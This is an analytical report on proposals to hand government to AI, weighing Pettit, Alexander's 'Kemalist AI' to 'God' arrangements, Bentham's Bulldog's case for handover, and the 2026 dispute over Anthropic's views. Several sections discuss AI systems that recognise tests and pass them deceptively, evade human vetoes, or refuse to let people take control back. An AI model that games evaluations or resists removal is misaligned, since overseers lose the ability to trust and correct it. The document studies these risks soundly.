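Pettit later used an example from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald adores his wife Nora and refuses her very little, though he forbids her to eat macaroons. The law and customs of the time would have supported him if he had forbidden much more. Nora has plenty of choices, but she keeps them by keeping Torvald in a good mood. Laws also restrict people's choices, but Pettit doesn't count them as domination if the people who live under them share control of them equally.

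Pettit's account supports treating an AI as a master only if people cannot remove it. Such an AI would dominate everyone, even if it governed well and rarely gave an order, whereas one that people could dismiss might make most of a country's decisions without dominating anybody.

Matthew Kramer, a critic of Pettit, imagines a giant who is stronger and cleverer than everyone else in his community. He could rule them all, but he hates the idea and goes to live alone in a cave. Kramer thinks it absurd that the giant makes his neighbours unfree, since there is almost no chance that he will interfere with them. If an AI were just as unlikely to mistreat people, its power might not make them unfree either. But the giant has left, whereas a governing AI would run the courts and the army. Kramer also tells his readers what the giant wants, while people governed by an AI would have to find out what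 it wants.

On the opposing view, governments should be judged by how well people's lives go, and democracy is valuable because it usually governs better than the alternatives. The economist Amartya Sen observed, for example, that no functioning democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine. If an AI prevented more deaths than elected governments do, someone who holds this view would have good reason to prefer it. John Stuart Mill also judged governments by their effects on people's happiness, but he argued in 1861 that even a good despot would harm his subjects, because people with no part in public affairs stop thinking about them and become passive.

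Many people fall between these two views and treat agency as one good among several. They might therefore accept an AI's rule to avoid extinction but not to get slightly better hospitals. Both sides also have reason to object to a ruler whose benevolence is in doubt.

### Alexander's forms of AI rule

Alexander compares the state to a service that provides order, coordination and redistribution. People would let robots collect the rubbish if robots did it better than humans, and he sees no reason to treat legislators or presidents differently. He thinks those who object are treating the state as the expression of a people, who want one of their own at the top.

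Pettit's account gives another reason to object, unrelated to national pride. People might be unable to take back control from the AI, whereas a household can cancel its contract with a rubbish company. Someone who would refuse a human king for life because he could not be removed can refuse an AI on the same grounds.

Alexander describes five arrangements, from weakest to strongest. The weakest, "Kemalist AI", is named after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army saw itself as the guardian of his republic. Alexander argues that would-be tyrants currently fail because they need workers and soldiers, most of whom believe in democracy. If AI replaced both, whoever commanded the military AI could seize power. If several officials had to approve each order, they could still seize power by conspiring. He also considers requiring 51 per cent of voters to approve every order with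 private digital keys, but doubts anyone would adopt such a system. He would therefore align the AI soldiers to democracy, so they would refuse to help anyone overthrow it.

He says this is not fundamentally different from depending on what human soldiers believe, "just more final". But human soldiers are separate people who retire, and their families live under the government they defend. If all the AI soldiers were copies of one system, a fault in its idea of democracy would affect the whole army at once. An army that guards democracy also gets to decide when to intervene. Turkey's army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and the officers who took power in 1960 had the deposed prime minister hanged.

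In Alexander's next arrangement, "President Claude", a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for office. He asks whether readers would vote for an AI that could not lie, had no wants of its own and agreed with them more than any human candidate did. In "Parliament of Angels", each citizen has an AI delegate that learns their political views, then negotiates and votes as the citizen would with better information and thousands of spare hours. In the most powerful form, "God", people become convinced that an AI is fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

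| Arrangement | What AI would control | How people could overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | The use of armed force | Only if the AI soldiers accepted the change |
| President Claude | The government, between elections | Vote for another candidate |
| Parliament of Angels | Each citizen's vote, by default | Override the delegate and vote directly |
| God | The direction of society | Only if the AI allowed it |

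The weakest arrangement is therefore not the easiest to reverse. Alexander assumes the AI army already exists when he introduces President Claude, so removing the AI president would depend on whether AI soldiers enforced the election result. A citizen with no time to study a bill would seldom know when to override their AI delegate, and the company that trained millions of delegates could influence how they all read the same bill.

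A candidate that is perfect by definition is hard to refuse. Anyone who votes for it accepts only that a perfect president would be better than a flawed one. Winning an election would also be poor evidence that a real AI was perfect, since it might have won by being the most persuasive candidate.

### The argument from better decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought, the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a more ambitious case. He argues that AI could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and much faster at making decisions. Speed matters because an intelligence explosion might require many difficult choices in a short time.

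He wants to give authority only to an AI that thinks carefully about ethics and changes its values when it finds good reasons to. Every past society accepted practices that now seem terrible, such as slavery or torture, so ours is probably making similar mistakes. An AI that permanently preserved our current values would make those mistakes permanent too.

Bentham's Bulldog compares three possible futures. In an optimal world, AI pursues the correct moral values. If there are no objectively correct values, AI could instead pursue a compromise between the views that people would reach after careful reflection. In an unguided world, which he expects if people stay in charge, nobody aims at any particular set of values. He guesses that the compromise is worth less than a tenth of the optimal world, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the compromise. If he is right, keeping humans in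 control would mean losing more than 99 per cent of the future's potential value.

The losses are so large because he expects most future minds to be digital and exist in enormous numbers, so small differences in moral theory have huge effects. For example, some philosophers judge a population by its total happiness. Others think that adding a person makes the world better only if that person's happiness is above a certain level. A civilisation that filled space with barely happy minds might be nearly ideal to the first group and worse than nothing to the second.

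He thinks AI should meet six conditions before people hand over most decisions to it. It should have no hidden aims, be good at philosophy, be willing to revise its values, have stable preferences, be far more intelligent than people, and have done well at less important tasks such as running a company. He says today's AI fails to meet at least one of these conditions because its preferences are not consistent over time.

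He also answers the objection that a handover would take away people's political rights in several ways. Citizens already leave most decisions to representatives, children cannot vote, and nobody thinks the public should vote on which cancer drugs to develop. People could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe. And if digital minds can suffer, excluding them from power could harm far more beings than a handover would.

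The first two comparisons are weaker than they look, because voters can replace their representatives and children grow up. The concern for digital minds is more serious, since people might well mistreat minds unlike their own. But laws can protect beings who do not govern, as they already protect infants and some animals.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans could hand over control by giving political rights to digital minds, which would eventually outnumber human voters. This would give great power to whoever can copy those minds. About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. A company that could run 160 million copies of an AI with the right to vote could outvote all of them, even if every copy voted sincerely.

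His preference for an AI that revises its values also rules out one possible reply to Pettit. A defender of handover could say that an AI with permanently fixed values would be more like a constitution than a master, because it could not turn against people on a whim. People still couldn't challenge how it applied those values, but they would know roughly what to expect. They would not have that assurance with an AI that followed its own moral reasoning wherever it led.

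### Consent, democracy and usefulness

The writer Ruxandra Teslo met an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not want this, but the only other outcome he could see after superintelligence was the one he feared most, that everyone might die. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that people with such views are taking enormous risks without a clear account of the good future they hope to reach. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete description of a handover so far.

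Teslo asks what democracy would mean in a society whose direction people no longer decide, and when most of humanity would get to agree to it. She also sees no satisfying answer to how people would remain useful to one another if AI did all the work. This last worry is more about automation than about who governs, since a human government could preside over a country with no jobs and a ruling AI could reserve work for people. People also matter to their friends and children for reasons unrelated to jobs. But they would have fewer occasions to rely on one another if they no longer worked or governed together.

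Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks a handover could happen without anyone deciding on it. OpenAI published his October 2026 Harvard lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are his own. In it, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than any rival that employs people. Human managers would only slow it down, so its owners would have a strong reason to stop interfering. If this happened throughout the world economy, markets might come to serve machines at least as much as people.

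Ball leaves open whether this would make people poor. The machines might value humans and share their wealth, or a few people might hold extraordinary power while everyone else had none. He uses "the silent consensus" to mean the common but seldom stated assumption that human primacy will end in one of these ways. His example shows how competition could produce the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also shows that people who would vote against a handover might still bring one about through their decisions as managers and investors.

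Ball calls his position "human chauvinism". *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile article in The Harvard Salient, reports his argument that people's history of building civilisation justifies their continued control of it, even if AI systems "join that conversation". It criticises him for never explaining what makes human life valuable and for proposing remedies that could leave a few companies with a monopoly. The first criticism has some force, because having built something does not show that you are the best party to run it. But opponents of handover can argue, with Pettit, that nobody should live at the mercy of a ruler they cannot remove, which does not require claiming that humans are superior.

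Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote in November that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Wang's essay *Superintelligence is Arriving* takes the same side. But a company that refuses to hand over control still faces the problem in Ball's example, because it has to compete with others that let AI decide.

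### Whether anyone could verify benevolence

Alexander's God and the six conditions of Bentham's Bulldog both assume that people could find out whether an AI was benevolent. Teslo doubts that they could. How much people learn when an AI passes a test depends on how often a bad AI can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose people start out 90 per cent confident that an AI is benevolent, and that a benevolent AI always passes their tests. A pass raises their confidence to about 99 per cent if a bad AI would pass only 10 per cent of the time, but only to about 92 per cent if a bad AI would recognise most of the tests and pass 80 per cent of the time.

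Researchers could also look inside the AI for signs of hidden aims. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that such methods will improve enough to show whether an AI has them, and says that in 500 years we will either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead. However, an AI could keep people alive without being benevolent, for example because it still needed them. In his Toronto lectures, Christiano said that no available remedy for cheating and deception in AI was yet reliable.

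Even an honest AI might have mistaken moral views, and philosophers disagree about what would count as a correct answer in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI is better at philosophy than they are. But he also expects people to strongly resist an AI's most valuable advice. People could adopt conclusions that seemed right to them without giving up control, but if a conclusion seemed monstrous, they could not easily tell whether the AI had discovered a moral truth or made a terrible mistake.

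### Who would have to agree

A handover would affect everyone, including people in countries with no AI companies and people not yet born. A majority vote in one country's referendum would not count as consent from anyone else. Supporters can reply that nobody living today consented to the existing system of states either, but people can at least amend the constitutions they inherited.

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that the principle of freedom does not allow people to sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up the freedom that the principle protects. The same reasoning counts against permanently handing control to an AI, even if every voter approved, but not against an AI president with a four-year term, since voters could change their minds.

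Figures on how many people support handover are mostly guesses. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it, with an even higher share inside AI companies. This estimate is one writer's impression, not a survey result. Ball told Axios that the silent consensus was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that many who expect a handover do not think it is good. Counting everyone who expects one as a supporter would therefore overstate support.

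Williams describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public. This is plausible, but the polls cited in news coverage of the dispute were about other things. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Someone might oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity costs and still want an AI to run the country. To get useful results, pollsters would have to ask about particular arrangements, because voters might reject Alexander's God but welcome an AI delegate.

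### Whether people could take control back

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that handing over power could be irreversible but argues that leaving it with people carries the same danger. Humans have kept harmful institutions going for centuries, and a dictator with loyal AI soldiers might make his rule permanent. He would therefore like an early handover to include a legal process for people to take back control, something like a constitutional convention.

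The two cases differ more than he suggests. As long as people share power, they can postpone a handover for a year and still choose it later, but an AI with all the power might not let them take control back. His argument is a better reason to prevent a human dictatorship than to hurry the handover.

Ancient Rome had a reversible form of handover. For about three centuries, it could give a dictator wide powers in an emergency for at most six months. The office worked partly because the Senate and other magistrates stayed in place and the soldiers were citizens who expected to go home. By the first century BC, commanders had armies that depended on them for pay and land. Sulla became dictator without a time limit, though he later resigned, and Julius Caesar took the office for life. The legal right to take power back was useful only while someone other than the dictator could enforce it.

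An AI's authority could expire after a few years unless people voted to renew it. This would protect them better than a right to revoke that authority, because they would not need to organise against a ruler that might be better at politics than they were. But somebody would have to switch off the AI's access to banks, weapons and power stations when its term ended. If all the officials and soldiers were copies of the same AI, people could do little to enforce the expiry date.

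People could also keep a veto to protect themselves in case the AI's aims are bad. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, which would make his play worse. But nobody doubts that Carlsen is trying to win, whereas an AI ruler's aims may be uncertain. Suppose a benevolent AI's rule is worth 100 without a veto and 95 with one, because people would sometimes block good plans. A bad AI's rule is worth 0 without a veto and 60 with one. The veto is then worth having if the chance that the AI is bad is above about 8 per cent, or about 14 per cent if a bad AI could evade the veto half the time.

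Keeping human control as a safeguard has greater drawbacks when decisions are urgent. For example, a human veto might take too long during a cyberattack that lasts a few minutes. People could still let AI respond immediately and keep the right to review its powers afterwards.

### Whether institutions and skills would survive

A right to take control back has little value if nobody can govern without the AI. Suppose a country stopped training judges when AI took over the courts, and 4 per cent of the remaining human judges retired or died each year. After 25 years, about 36 per cent would be left, and many of them would not have heard a case for decades. Even if the law still allowed humans to return to the bench, the country might not have enough people able to do the job.

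Russell's enfeeblement argument suggests that this could happen even under an AI that encouraged people to study. A country could respond by having people govern one region without AI, or by running human courts alongside the AI ones. Regular exercises could test whether officials were able to take over, as long as the AI did not quietly help them. All this would cost money every year, and voters would find the expense harder to justify as the AI's record got longer.

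Institutions also depend on habits that are hard to practise in an exercise. People who lose an election accept the result partly because they expect to compete in another one. After two generations without real elections, a country might still have all its electoral laws but no experience of giving up power. Handing control to an AI therefore tends to become harder to reverse over time, even if the AI does nothing to prevent its removal. People might lose the chance to change their minds safely before they have seen enough of the AI to judge it.

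### The dispute over Anthropic's views

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that people will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also quoted Amodei, who had told the *New York Times* that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". She quoted a 2024 essay, too, in which he described a possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. An old Anthropic slide revealed in a lawsuit described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

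Her article included a reply from Anthropic, which said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. It also quoted his remark that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions than AI.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. According to Castro, Amodei said society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. He added that the case against autocracy applied "word for word" to government by AI. He accused the article of confusing government by AI with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He supports much of that automation, with limits where it threatens jobs or speeds up AI development too much. Axios stood by its report.

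The report and the denial can both be accurate, because Amodei was describing his own opinions and Mills's sources were describing other people's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything he knew Amodei had said in public, and traced the slide to a 2023 presentation that Amodei did not give. Williams was not convinced, because he thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing. He says other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

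Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear for a self-driving car but less so for the economy he described in his 2024 essay. An AI that decided how much income everyone received would in effect be governing. But he offered that economy as one possibility and said that the AI's decisions could be derived from human values, so the passage does not show that he wants to hand control to AI.

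Anthropic's guidance for Claude can be misread in a similar way. In it, Anthropic hopes that, if a true universal ethics exists, Claude will be a good agent according to it. Bentham's Bulldog approves of this wording because he wants a morally reflective AI to govern. But the passage is about Claude's character, and an AI can have good values without having authority over anyone.

OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month. Amodei replied that rivals, whom he did not name, were using phrases about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. One OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, said it was easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations, whatever their original goals, end up giving more of themselves to AI because it helps them succeed.

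### Whether human control is a stable alternative

Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies do not want a handover but have no better plan. He considers every alternative he knows of either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all. If he is right, companies that build superintelligence while promising to keep people in charge do not know how to keep that promise.

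Boaz Barak of OpenAI has proposed that people instead use AI to monitor other AI. Aligned systems would stay more capable than misaligned ones and so keep them too weak to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, Barak thinks that the present course will fail and that success would require limiting the rate of progress, but he does not know how to set or enforce a limit. His plan therefore depends on the sort of agreement that companies and governments had not reached by the end of 2026.

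Mowshowitz's claim covers only the plans he knows, so a stable form of human control may still be possible. He considers a handover a bad solution too, so his claim does not support one. Anyone who accepts his claim has a reason to stop building superintelligence, or at least to wait until someone has a better plan.

Competition is also a problem for supporters of handover. In Ball's example, the company that wastes the least effort wins, and an AI that spent some of its resources on human welfare would be at a disadvantage against one that did not. Handing control to a benevolent AI would therefore require an agreement to keep less scrupulous AIs out of power. Supporters can reply that people would have to manage this only once, because the benevolent AI could then hold off rivals by itself, whereas an agreement to keep humans in charge would have to hold indefinitely. That is an advantage,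 but it requires giving one AI enough power to defeat every challenger, including any who later want to remove it.
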